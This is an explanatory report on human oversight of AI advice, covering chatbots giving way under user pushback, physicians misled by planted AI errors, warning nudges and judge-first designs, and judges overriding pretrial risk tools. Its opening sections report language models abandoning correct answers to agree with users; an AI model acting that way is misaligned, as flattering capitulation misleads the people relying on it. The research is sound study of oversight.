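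*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) found that six older or smaller models differed widely in how well they resisted several rounds of persuasion. GPT-4o-mini resisted on 84% of general-knowledge questions but only 43% of medical ones. A small Llama model resisted on less than 5% of either type. Models gave way sooner when asked to state their confidence, so asking a chatbot how sure it is may make its answers less stable.

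None of these tests repeats the BCG case, and they mostly use questions with short, definite answers, so they do not show whether a current model would defend a bad business recommendation as GPT-4 did.

### Why the reply does not settle the dispute

Suppose a consultant asks a chatbot which of two brands to invest in. Northline's sales rose from $40 million to $52 million, or 30%, and Harrow's from $30 million to $36 million, or 20%. The chatbot recommends Northline. The consultant objects because she remembers from an interview with the sales director that $10 million of Northline's sales came from a single order that will not be repeated. Without that order, Northline's sales would have grown by only 5%.

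The chatbot might respond in either of two ways that sound sensible. It might agree that a one-off order should not count and recommend Harrow, or it might keep its original answer, reply that a large order shows strong demand, and add some figures about Northline's profits.

But suppose the consultant has misremembered, and the order was for Harrow. Without that order, Harrow's sales fell by 13%, and Northline was the better choice. If the chatbot doesn't have the interview notes, it receives the same message whether her memory is right or wrong. She therefore can't learn from its reply whether she remembered correctly, but she could find out in a minute by opening the notes.

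A model that has all the relevant information could do better, but Kim and Khashabi's averages suggest that its reaction to a challenge still reveals little about whether its answer was right. If users disputed 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones, each time saying what the answer should be, the models would give up 757 of the right answers and 929 of the wrong ones. Only 55% of the 1,686 abandoned answers would be wrong, compared with 50% of all the answers. Standing firm is a better sign, since 77% of the answers that the models kept would be right, but they would keep only 314 of the 2,000.

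If the user gives a full argument instead, an answer the model changes has a 60% chance of being wrong, and one it keeps has a 62% chance of being right. Whether the model changes its answer may be even less informative in real disputes, because the user's alternative in the experiment was always correct when the model was wrong, whereas a consultant may reject a bad recommendation and propose another bad one.

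Contesting a model's answer is less useful if the model always gives way or never does. A model that always gives way doesn't warn users when they are mistaken, and objecting to one that never gives way takes effort without correcting anything. The consultant can still override the recommendation in either case, but the argument has not helped her decide whether she should.

### Ways to check outside the argument

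Randazzo and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat, and the BCG experiment indirectly supports this. Most consultants without AI solved the case, so the files contained enough information to solve it. Like the chest radiologists scrolling through a scan, a consultant who went back to the interview notes would have had evidence that did not change when she doubted it.

Consultants without AI needed 38 minutes, and those with GPT-4 finished only 7 to 12 minutes sooner. Solving the whole case first and then consulting GPT-4 would have taken longer than never using it. Checking a single decisive claim is much quicker, as with the one-off order, but the consultant has to know which claim is decisive. In the BCG case, someone who checked only GPT-4's arithmetic against the spreadsheet could have found every figure correct and still missed the evidence in the interviews.

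Instead of arguing, users can present both answers for evaluation in a new conversation, as Kim and Khashabi advise. If half of the original answers are right, this comparison would raise accuracy to about 62%, slightly more than the 59% after the blunt assertion and the 61% after a full argument. A new conversation removes the pressure to agree with the user, but the result still depends on a model's judgement, and the models kept 44% of their wrong answers even when the right one was next to them.

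Randazzo and colleagues also suggest using "judge agents", separate AI systems that criticise the first one's output. They did not test this in their study. A second model can point out a mistake the consultant missed, but it may also make the same mistake, especially when the spreadsheet looks complete and the important details are in the interviews. The consultant has a reason to open the files if the two models disagree, but she may feel reassured without good reason if they agree.

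Changing a model's instructions helps with some problems. Randazzo and colleagues advise asking for neutral, academic replies, which might reduce the flattery. Costello and colleagues found that telling models to provide only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. But those models had been told to argue for a conclusion. A model that has misread an interview can follow the instruction to be accurate and still repeat its mistake in neutral language.

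## Doctors tested with an AI that gives wrong advice

The BCG consultants had files that could have exposed GPT-4's mistake, but many still chose the wrong brand. Medical researchers have studied this problem by giving doctors AI advice that the researchers know is wrong. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found that incorrect advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine out of ten studies. Newer trials test possible safeguards, such as training, an on-screen warning or having doctors form an opinion before they see the advice.

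### An AI that became less reliable

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, reports that the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly.

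In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every correct answer was an override. The physicians must have rejected the AI's answer in more than half of those cases, yet most did not report that the AI had got worse. The researchers mismatched the sounds and the visual cues in that block, so confusing evidence may explain some of the fall in accuracy.

Smaller declines in the AI's accuracy are hard for one person to detect. Suppose each heart sound is either normal or abnormal, a doctor working alone is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She and the AI disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, they disagree in 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of cases, or about 5 in 20. If the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, they disagree in about 9 cases out of 20, and at 50% they disagree in 10. The doctor could easily attribute the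 extra disagreements to a run of difficult patients. At 0% they would disagree in 16 cases, which ought to alarm her, but she will see fewer disagreements if the AI's answers influence her own.

A hospital could detect the decline much sooner. If 100 such doctors each judged 20 cases, a fall in the AI's reliability from 90% to 60% would raise the number of disagreements from about 520 to about 880, far more than chance could explain. Neely reports that the researchers favour such monitoring across thousands of decisions. This monitoring requires doctors to keep recording their own judgements, because staff who always agree with the AI leave no disagreements to count.

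### What training and experience protect against

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients) and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished.

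Half of the physicians could see the six original recommendations, and the other half could see a version in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of them. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but says trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

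Physicians offered the original advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered the flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Both groups were offered the same advice on three of the six cases. If they did equally well on those, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three.

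All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they also get AI-literacy training. That is compatible with the trial's result, because a course can teach doctors to ask better questions and to remember that chatbots make mistakes, but it can't tell them which of six fluent answers contains an error.

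Professional experience seems to help more. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

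| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestions were right. A hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell which radiologists were able to catch an error. Even the most experienced group followed or was misled by wrong suggestions more than half the time.

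Expertise also helped in other studies. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathology experts relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided judgements. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents with more advanced training were much less prone to automation bias (odds ratio 0.09), although only 20 residents took part. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study of nearly 800 people who used an AI to identify skin conditions. Fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, but physicians did not show this pattern.

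### When medical knowledge is no help

Doctors did much worse when an AI's label was wrong and they had to discover this from patients' results. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked physicians to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. The physicians decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

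The labels were unrelated to how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered, whatever their label. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 70 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

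The labels looked accurate because physicians followed them. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the 30 others, because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. Kaur and colleagues give the example of police patrols, where the same thing happens because officers make arrests wherever a model sends them. A physician could have found the mistake by comparing only treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups.

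In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was zero. The physicians rated it at 68 for "highly sensitive" patients and 47 for the others. The drug seemed to work because many treated patients recovered. Physicians had to see how untreated patients did to learn that it didn't work, but on average they left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated.

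These physicians made the same mistakes as members of the public in an earlier version of the study. Expertise probably protected the radiologists because they could compare a suggestion with what they knew about mammograms, while nobody knew anything about the invented disease. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification can be reasonable without such knowledge, but they argue that the physicians' final ratings should still have reflected the recoveries they had seen.

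Training in critical thinking might help doctors here. Viñas told DHInsights (*Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence*, 2026) that such training has reduced the tendency to see causes where there are none. It could teach doctors to ask what happened to untreated patients, which a course on prompting chatbots might not cover.

### A warning attached to each recommendation

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) also tried showing doctors which advice to doubt. They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group also received a *nudge*, a cue that steers people's attention while leaving them free to choose.

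The nudge had two parts. The first reported ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The second was a coloured light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. In the trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences explains how the light worked:

1. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
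2. The light was red if their average rating was lower than ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
3. It was orange if the average was higher than that but below 100%.
4. It was green only if the average was 100%.

For example, if ChatGPT were usually right 90% of the time, ratings of 95%, 85% and 60% would average 80% and produce a red light. If that average were accurate, four out of five such recommendations would still be correct. Doctors should therefore check the advice when they see a red light, since overriding it automatically would do more harm than good.

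Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covers both correct and flawed advice, so the result doesn't establish that these physicians made more correct overrides. They may have caught more errors, but they may also have followed correct advice more readily when the light was not red.

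The warning may also have worked better in the trial than it would in a hospital, because the researchers had inserted the errors and the three models were checking for mistakes they had not made. When ChatGPT itself misdiagnoses a patient, other models may make the same mistake, and GPT-5.1 would be evaluating its own answer. The light could then be green beside a wrong diagnosis. A fairer test would use errors that ChatGPT had made on its own.

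### Whether doctors should judge first

Another possible remedy is cognitive forcing, which the heart-sound trial tested on one group of physicians. Neely reports that it did not improve their performance. In the last block, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first.

Earlier evidence was more encouraging. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 people and found that they reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews this research and also cites a study in which 373 people made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In that study, three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who were less inclined to enjoy thinking hard.

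In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared both orders, AI first and AI second, in a trial with 70 US physicians. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. One group pasted a case vignette into the system and read its analysis before writing their own. The other group wrote their answers using conventional resources, pasted them in with the vignette, and then decided whether to revise them. The system also listed where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis. Physicians could then discuss the case with it.

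Physicians who saw the AI's analysis before assessing the case scored 85%. Those who assessed the case first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not statistically significant. No group revised its answers without AI, so some of the second group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of the physicians who used it.

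| Trial | Task | Errors in the advice | Aid tested | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-sound trial | Classifying heart sounds | Reliability lowered from 90% to 0% | Judging first | No improvement |
| AI-literacy trial | Six vignettes | Planted in three cases | None (everyone was trained) | Errors lowered scores by 14 points |
| Nudge trial | Six vignettes | Planted in three cases | Accuracy reminder and coloured light | Scores 7.6 points higher |
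| Teammate trial | Up to six vignettes | GPT-4's own | Synthesis, with the AI first or second | Scores 10 or 7 points higher than without AI |

Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to patients, than those who made their own judgment first. When the second group then read the AI's analysis, their scores for these decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

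The AI may have been less useful as a second opinion because it had already received the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues told it to disregard them, but they still influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, GPT-4's analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. A physician who finds her own diagnoses on the AI's list may think that it has independently confirmed them. Designers could prevent this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives her answers.

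In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied how seeing an AI's advice before or after making a judgment affects overrides. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had judged first. Those who had judged first revised only about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's, and were less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

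Judging first made the radiologists rely less on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The table shows their accuracy on the findings where the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI first | 96% | 62% |
| Judged first | 94% | 66% |

On these figures, judging first raises accuracy by 4 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 2 when the AI is right. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the net change is 4(1 − *a*) − 2*a*, which is positive only when *a* is less than two-thirds. The AI was right on 94% of findings, and at that rate judging first would lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. The differences are small and come from few people, so the two-thirds threshold is only a rough guide. But it helps explain why judging first brought no benefit in the teammate trial, where GPT-4 usually did better than the physicians.

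It can't explain the last block of the heart-sound trial, where the AI was always wrong and judging independently should have helped. The physicians' own judgements may have been poor, since the sounds and visual cues did not match, and judging first would have helped little if they were close to guesses. If there were only two possible answers, the AI would have agreed with a physician exactly when she was mistaken, so it could have confirmed her mistakes or led her to abandon correct judgements, but never alerted her to an error. Chance may also account for some of the 13-point gap between the groups, since the trial had only 48 physicians.

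Differences between participants may also matter. Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments on forcing mostly used laypeople. A forced pause might help people who have no stake in the task, but doctors may already be thinking about the case. Like the chest radiologists, they need evidence that could settle a disagreement.

The kind of answer doctors have to give also affects how much harm bad advice can do. The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study estimated percentages, so they could compromise, and they gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own. An expert who first estimated 40% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 60% might settle on about 50%. If 40% was correct, the error would be about 10 points instead of 20. A physician who has to classify a heart sound as normal or abnormal can't compromise in this way.

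### What the experiments leave out

A vignette gives the doctor and the AI the same written facts, so the doctor loses one of the best reasons for overriding the AI, which is knowing something it doesn't. Adam Hart, the nurse in Henderson, objected to the fluids because he had noticed a catheter below the patient's collarbone. A vignette about the patient would have mentioned the catheter, and a language model might then have flagged the problem itself. Everett and colleagues note that doctors normally have to gather such facts by questioning and examining patients and choosing tests. They add that vignettes may favour language models because their training data often includes similar texts.

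Errors were also unusually common. Physicians who received flawed advice in the Lahore trials got wrong recommendations half the time, and nearly a third of the recommendations were wrong in the main part of the mammogram experiment. A doctor who sees one mistake in a hundred recommendations may stop looking for mistakes. Participants know they are in an experiment and may be more suspicious than usual. It is hard to say whether these studies exaggerate the problem or understate it.

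The heart-sound AI went from fairly reliable to always wrong within a single experiment. Neely notes that most failures in practice are far less abrupt. An AI may slowly become less accurate as a hospital's patients or equipment change, and a doctor who has worked with it for years could adjust to the decline without noticing. But she would have time to learn what happened to some of her patients, which might reveal errors that the trial's participants had no chance to discover. The trial also tested only one diagnostic skill, and 38% of its participants were still in training.

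None of the trials made it difficult or risky to disagree with the AI. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* describes a commentary that lists four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Participants in the trials had the last two automatically, because they could enter a different answer without persuading a colleague or risking a penalty.

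Neely proposes that organisations test their staff by planting errors in the cases they review and counting how many they catch. This would measure performance under a normal workload, with errors as rare as the organisation chose. If one recommendation in 100 contained a planted error, a doctor who reviewed 50 a day would see one every two days on average. The hospital would have to correct any missed error before it affected a patient, and the test would cover only the kinds of mistake that someone had thought to plant.

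## Judges who depart from bail recommendations

Unlike the doctors in these trials, judges who set bail decide real cases in public, and some have to win elections to keep their jobs. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides what happens to the defendant until trial. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as drug treatment, demand money, or order detention. Demanding money often has the same effect as ordering detention. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White's case. Police in Kentucky arrested him in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

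### What a risk tool tells the judge

A pretrial risk tool predicts *misconduct*, which here means failing to appear in court or being arrested for a new offence before the case ends. Most such tools use older statistical methods rather than machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a review of the field (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026). From 2011 to 2013, Kentucky used a checklist of 12 questions. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, and 2 each for earlier misdemeanour convictions, an earlier failure to appear in court, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse. A defendant with all four scored 13, which counted as moderate risk. One more point, for lacking a verified means of support, made the defendant high risk.

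Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic city where 62 judges decided 37,855 cases between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The tool recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. Otherwise it recommended release, often with regular check-ins.

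The report also gave facts that the scores left out, such as the details of the charge, the defendant's address and any signs of mental illness that a court officer had noted. Judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The researchers counted defendants as detained if they stayed in jail because they did not pay bail. Recommendations to release were much more common, so out of every 100 cases, judges overrode the recommendation to detain in about nine and the recommendation to release in about ten.

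### Outcomes that nobody can observe

When a judge releases someone against the tool's advice, the court later learns whether that person missed a hearing or was arrested again. If the judge overrides the tool to detain someone, the defendant is in jail and has no chance to do either, so nobody finds out whether jail was necessary. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judges' decisions select which cases have a known outcome.

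A judge may have detained people because of something the score left out. Detained people may therefore differ from released people with the same score, so the simple fix of assuming that both groups would have behaved alike may fail.

Angelova and colleagues found a better solution in the way the city assigned cases. Defendants went before whichever judge was on duty, so judges working comparable shifts saw similar groups of people. Suppose that Judge Reed hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants, of whom 136 (17%) commit misconduct. The method works as follows:

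1. **Match the release rate.** A court that followed the algorithm could also release 800 people, choosing those with the lowest scores. Judge Reed released 700 of these and detained the other 100, releasing 100 higher-scoring people instead. The task is to estimate how all 800 low-scoring people would have behaved.
2. **Look at other judges.** Among similar low-scoring defendants, Judge Shaw released 80%, and 12% of those released committed misconduct. Judge Patel released 90%, and 13% did.
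3. **Extend the line.** Misconduct rises by one percentage point for every ten points of release. A judge who released all the low-scoring defendants would therefore see a rate of about 14%, or 112 people out of 800.
4. **Compare.** Judge Reed's choices led to 136 cases of misconduct, 24 more than the algorithm's.

The researchers drew such lines through the results of all 62 judges at many score cutoffs, then calculated how many judges did worse than the algorithm, adjusting for chance. The lines required little extrapolation at the lower scores, where at least one judge usually released everyone.

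Comparing a judge with the algorithm at the same release rate separates skill from strictness. A judge who wants to jail fewer people than the algorithm's designers did will override many recommendations to detain. The method tests whether the judge chose the right people to release, so it does not count this leniency as a mistake.

The same approach also lets us compare a judge's decisions with random release. If 15% of all 1,000 defendants would commit misconduct when released, releasing 800 of them at random would lead to about 120 cases. Judge Reed's decisions led to 136, about 16 more than random release would.

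### Most judges did worse than the algorithm

In the real city, about 90% of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate (standard error 6.1 percentage points), while the other 10% did better than the algorithm. About 69% did worse than random selection, though this figure is much less certain (standard error 14.1 percentage points). On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. More accurate judges also tended to produce smaller racial gaps in release.

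These results depend heavily on using case assignment. If the researchers had instead considered only the best and worst possible behaviour of the detained, the share of judges doing worse could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version of their method, which extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge, still put the share at 87% or more.

By their figures, jail also seems to have prevented little misconduct. They estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would have committed misconduct if everyone had been released. The judges released 83%, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. That is about 13 cases per 100 defendants instead of 15, so jailing the other 17 people prevented between one and two cases. By this estimate, the people the judges jailed were less risky than those they released. But the 14.7% has a standard error of one percentage point, so the two groups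 may have been about equally risky.

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues report a similar pattern. Judges who usually followed recommendations to release let out more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom followed them. Recidivism rates did not differ between the defendants assigned to the two groups of judges. If the groups saw similar defendants, the stricter judges' overrides kept many people in jail without making the public safer.

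A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to point the other way. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge the recommendations of a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment, in randomly selected cases. The judge chose between cash bail and release without payment. The judge agreed with the tool 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, but the judge's decisions became no more accurate. The tool's recommendations alone would have been less accurate than the judge at predicting missed hearings and new violent crime.

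The two studies made different comparisons. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail in 37% of the cases where the judge did not see its advice, while the judge imposed it in 25%. Many of the tool's extra errors were recommendations of cash bail for people who would have caused no trouble. A tool can rank defendants well and still give poor advice if its designers set the threshold for bail too low. Angelova and colleagues removed the effect of the threshold by matching release rates, so they tested only the ranking. The Dane County result is therefore a good reason to doubt that tool's recommendations, but it does not show that judges rank defendants better than algorithms do.

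The judges in the mid-Atlantic city also had little chance to learn anything that wasn't in the report. They had usually decided before they saw the defendant, and the prosecutor was almost never at the hearing. Judges who hear real arguments might have more useful information of their own.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm at least as often as the other judges and used its inputs in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues tested the second point by building models that imitated each group's decisions using only those inputs. The two models performed almost identically, so the difference between the groups probably came from how they used other information.

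The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact helped much in predicting risk. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. The table shows some other differences. As a rough guide, a difference smaller than twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

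| Better judges compared with the others | Difference in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Set money bail | −9.9 | 5.0 |
| Set drug and alcohol conditions | +9.3 | 3.2 |
| Ordered supervision before trial | +12.8 | 5.8 |
| Gave weight to race, gender and similar traits (survey) | −19.0 | 9.8 |
| Gave weight to mental health, drug use and finances (survey) | +16.4 | 8.1 |

The weaker and better judges also seemed to react differently after hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial for something else. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The difference between the groups is uncertain, however, with a standard error of about 3 points if the two estimates are independent.

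This evidence about what makes a good judge is much weaker than the evidence that most judges did badly. Ten per cent of 62 judges is about six people, and the researchers could not reliably identify them. For these comparisons, they counted a judge as "high-skill" if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%, so even a judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would have qualified. Only 28 judges answered the survey.

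The researchers tested eight characteristics as predictors of a judge's skill, including experience, politics and how often the judge overrode the algorithm. Only a background in policing was statistically significant. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the better group (standard error 11.8). But even if none of the eight mattered, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one would appear statistically significant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also point to the small sample and call the evidence on how the better judges use information suggestive.

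Judges do seem to differ in skill. Their results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjustment for noise. A court could use such records to decide which judges' overrides to review, but it would need hundreds of cases per judge and could still be wrong about individual judges.

### How a recommendation changes the cost of a mistake

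When a released defendant hurts someone, the release looks like a mistake, but nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have caused no trouble. This missing information is a problem for researchers, but it shields judges from blame for jailing people unnecessarily. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed 27 judges in four large American courts, and several said they feared the news media. Judges in one county had a rule, named after the local newspaper, to avoid any decision that could put them in the paper the next day.

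A recommendation can shift some of the blame for a bail decision away from the judge. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how a judge might weigh leniency against money bail. The expected downside of leniency is the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame that would follow. The expected downside of money bail is the chance that the defendant ends up in jail multiplied by the downside to the judge of jailing someone.

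Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the blame for it would be a loss of 10 units to the judge. Leniency then has an expected loss of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge counts as a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge requires it. Now suppose the state recommends leniency, and the judge can cite that recommendation if something goes wrong. If that reduces the blame from 10 units to 6, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.2, and the judge releases the defendant even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20%.

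A change in Kentucky law in June 2011 created a natural experiment, allowing a comparison of judges' decisions with and without a recommendation. Judges could already hear from a court officer whether a defendant's risk was low, moderate or high. The new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It gave no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the scoring stayed the same. The recommendation added no new prediction, so it should not have changed judges' decisions if recommendations matter only because they convey predictions.

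The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who did not have to pay bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants who scored 13, the top of the moderate range, with those who scored 14, the bottom of the high range. Before the law, those who scored 13 were 6.5 percentage points more likely to receive lenient decisions, partly because judges heard "moderate" instead of "high". Afterwards the difference was 12.7 points. This 6.2-point increase is large compared with the 16% of defendants scoring 14 who received lenient decisions.

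But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To account for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The difference there grew only slightly, from 7.9 to 9.9 points, which implies that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the remaining 20%, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions in marginal cases by 4.6 to 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

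Lenient decisions also increased where the label gave judges almost no new information. Among people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, they rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%.

Albright's Kentucky study is strong evidence that recommendations influence judges beyond the information they provide, but weaker evidence that they do so by reducing blame. Kentucky's judges had to give a reason if they overrode the recommendation, and some may have wanted to respect the legislature's wishes. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) consider a model that could also explain the results, in which any departure from a recommendation makes the decision-maker worse off, whether or not it leads to an error. Albright also measured only what judges decided, so the study does not show whether the additional lenient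 decisions were right.

Judges' own words give some support to the idea that they use risk scores to deflect blame. One told Esthappan that he sometimes used a score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn’t want us to do". But judges did this selectively, citing scores that supported a politically difficult decision and setting aside those that did not, often with a phrase such as "despite the risk score". Jailing someone with a low score carried no political risk, so judges needed scores as justification mainly when they were lenient.

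### Judges who face re-election

A judge who releases a defendant despite a recommendation to detain is open to more blame, because the judge has ignored a warning on the record. This should matter most when voters are paying attention. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and that their release decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

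If these judges had come to trust the algorithm more or learned to use it better, the change should have lasted. Misconduct rates changed little, but this is weak evidence about the overrides the judges gave up. The tool recommended detention in only about a fifth of cases, so even a clear change among those defendants might barely affect the overall rate. The sample was also small, with 17 judges facing re-election and 38 who were not.

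Fear of blame could also explain the judges' reaction to violent crimes by unrelated defendants. Angelova and colleagues treat it as an overreaction to a vivid event that made other defendants seem more dangerous than they were. Albright suggests that such crimes may instead increase public scrutiny of lenient judges. If so, a judge could estimate the risk correctly and still detain more people for a few shifts.

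### Mistakes or value judgements?

So far, this section has counted a release as wrong if the defendant commits misconduct. A judge might also care about whether the defendant would lose a job or whether the crime deserves a harsh response. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) argues that choosing what to predict is itself a value judgement, and cites research from Virginia in which judges who had risk scores at sentencing also considered factors such as age. When an override looks like a bad prediction, the judge may have accepted the algorithm's prediction but had another aim.

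Angelova and colleagues first reply that, by law, bail judges in the city they studied may consider only the risk of misconduct, a limit stated explicitly in the judges' instructions. Sentencing judges, by contrast, may pursue several aims. A bail judge who pursues other aims still falls short of the legal task, though not necessarily because of poor predictions.

The researchers also tested whether the apparently weak judges had other aims, such as preventing serious crimes rather than missed hearings. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The weaker judges were not trading accuracy for racial fairness, since accuracy and fairness tended to go together. Judges who favoured a particular group should have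 looked more skilled when defendants were compared only with others in the same group. But within every group the researchers examined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

These checks make it unlikely that a few common preferences explain most of the poor results, but they cannot detect reasons that vary from case to case. A judge who releases one defendant to care for a sick parent and another to keep a job may be following a consistent principle that no recorded category captures. Judges also do not necessarily follow the legal rule. Esthappan found that many judges in other cities used their own moral views of particular charges to decide when a score was legitimate.

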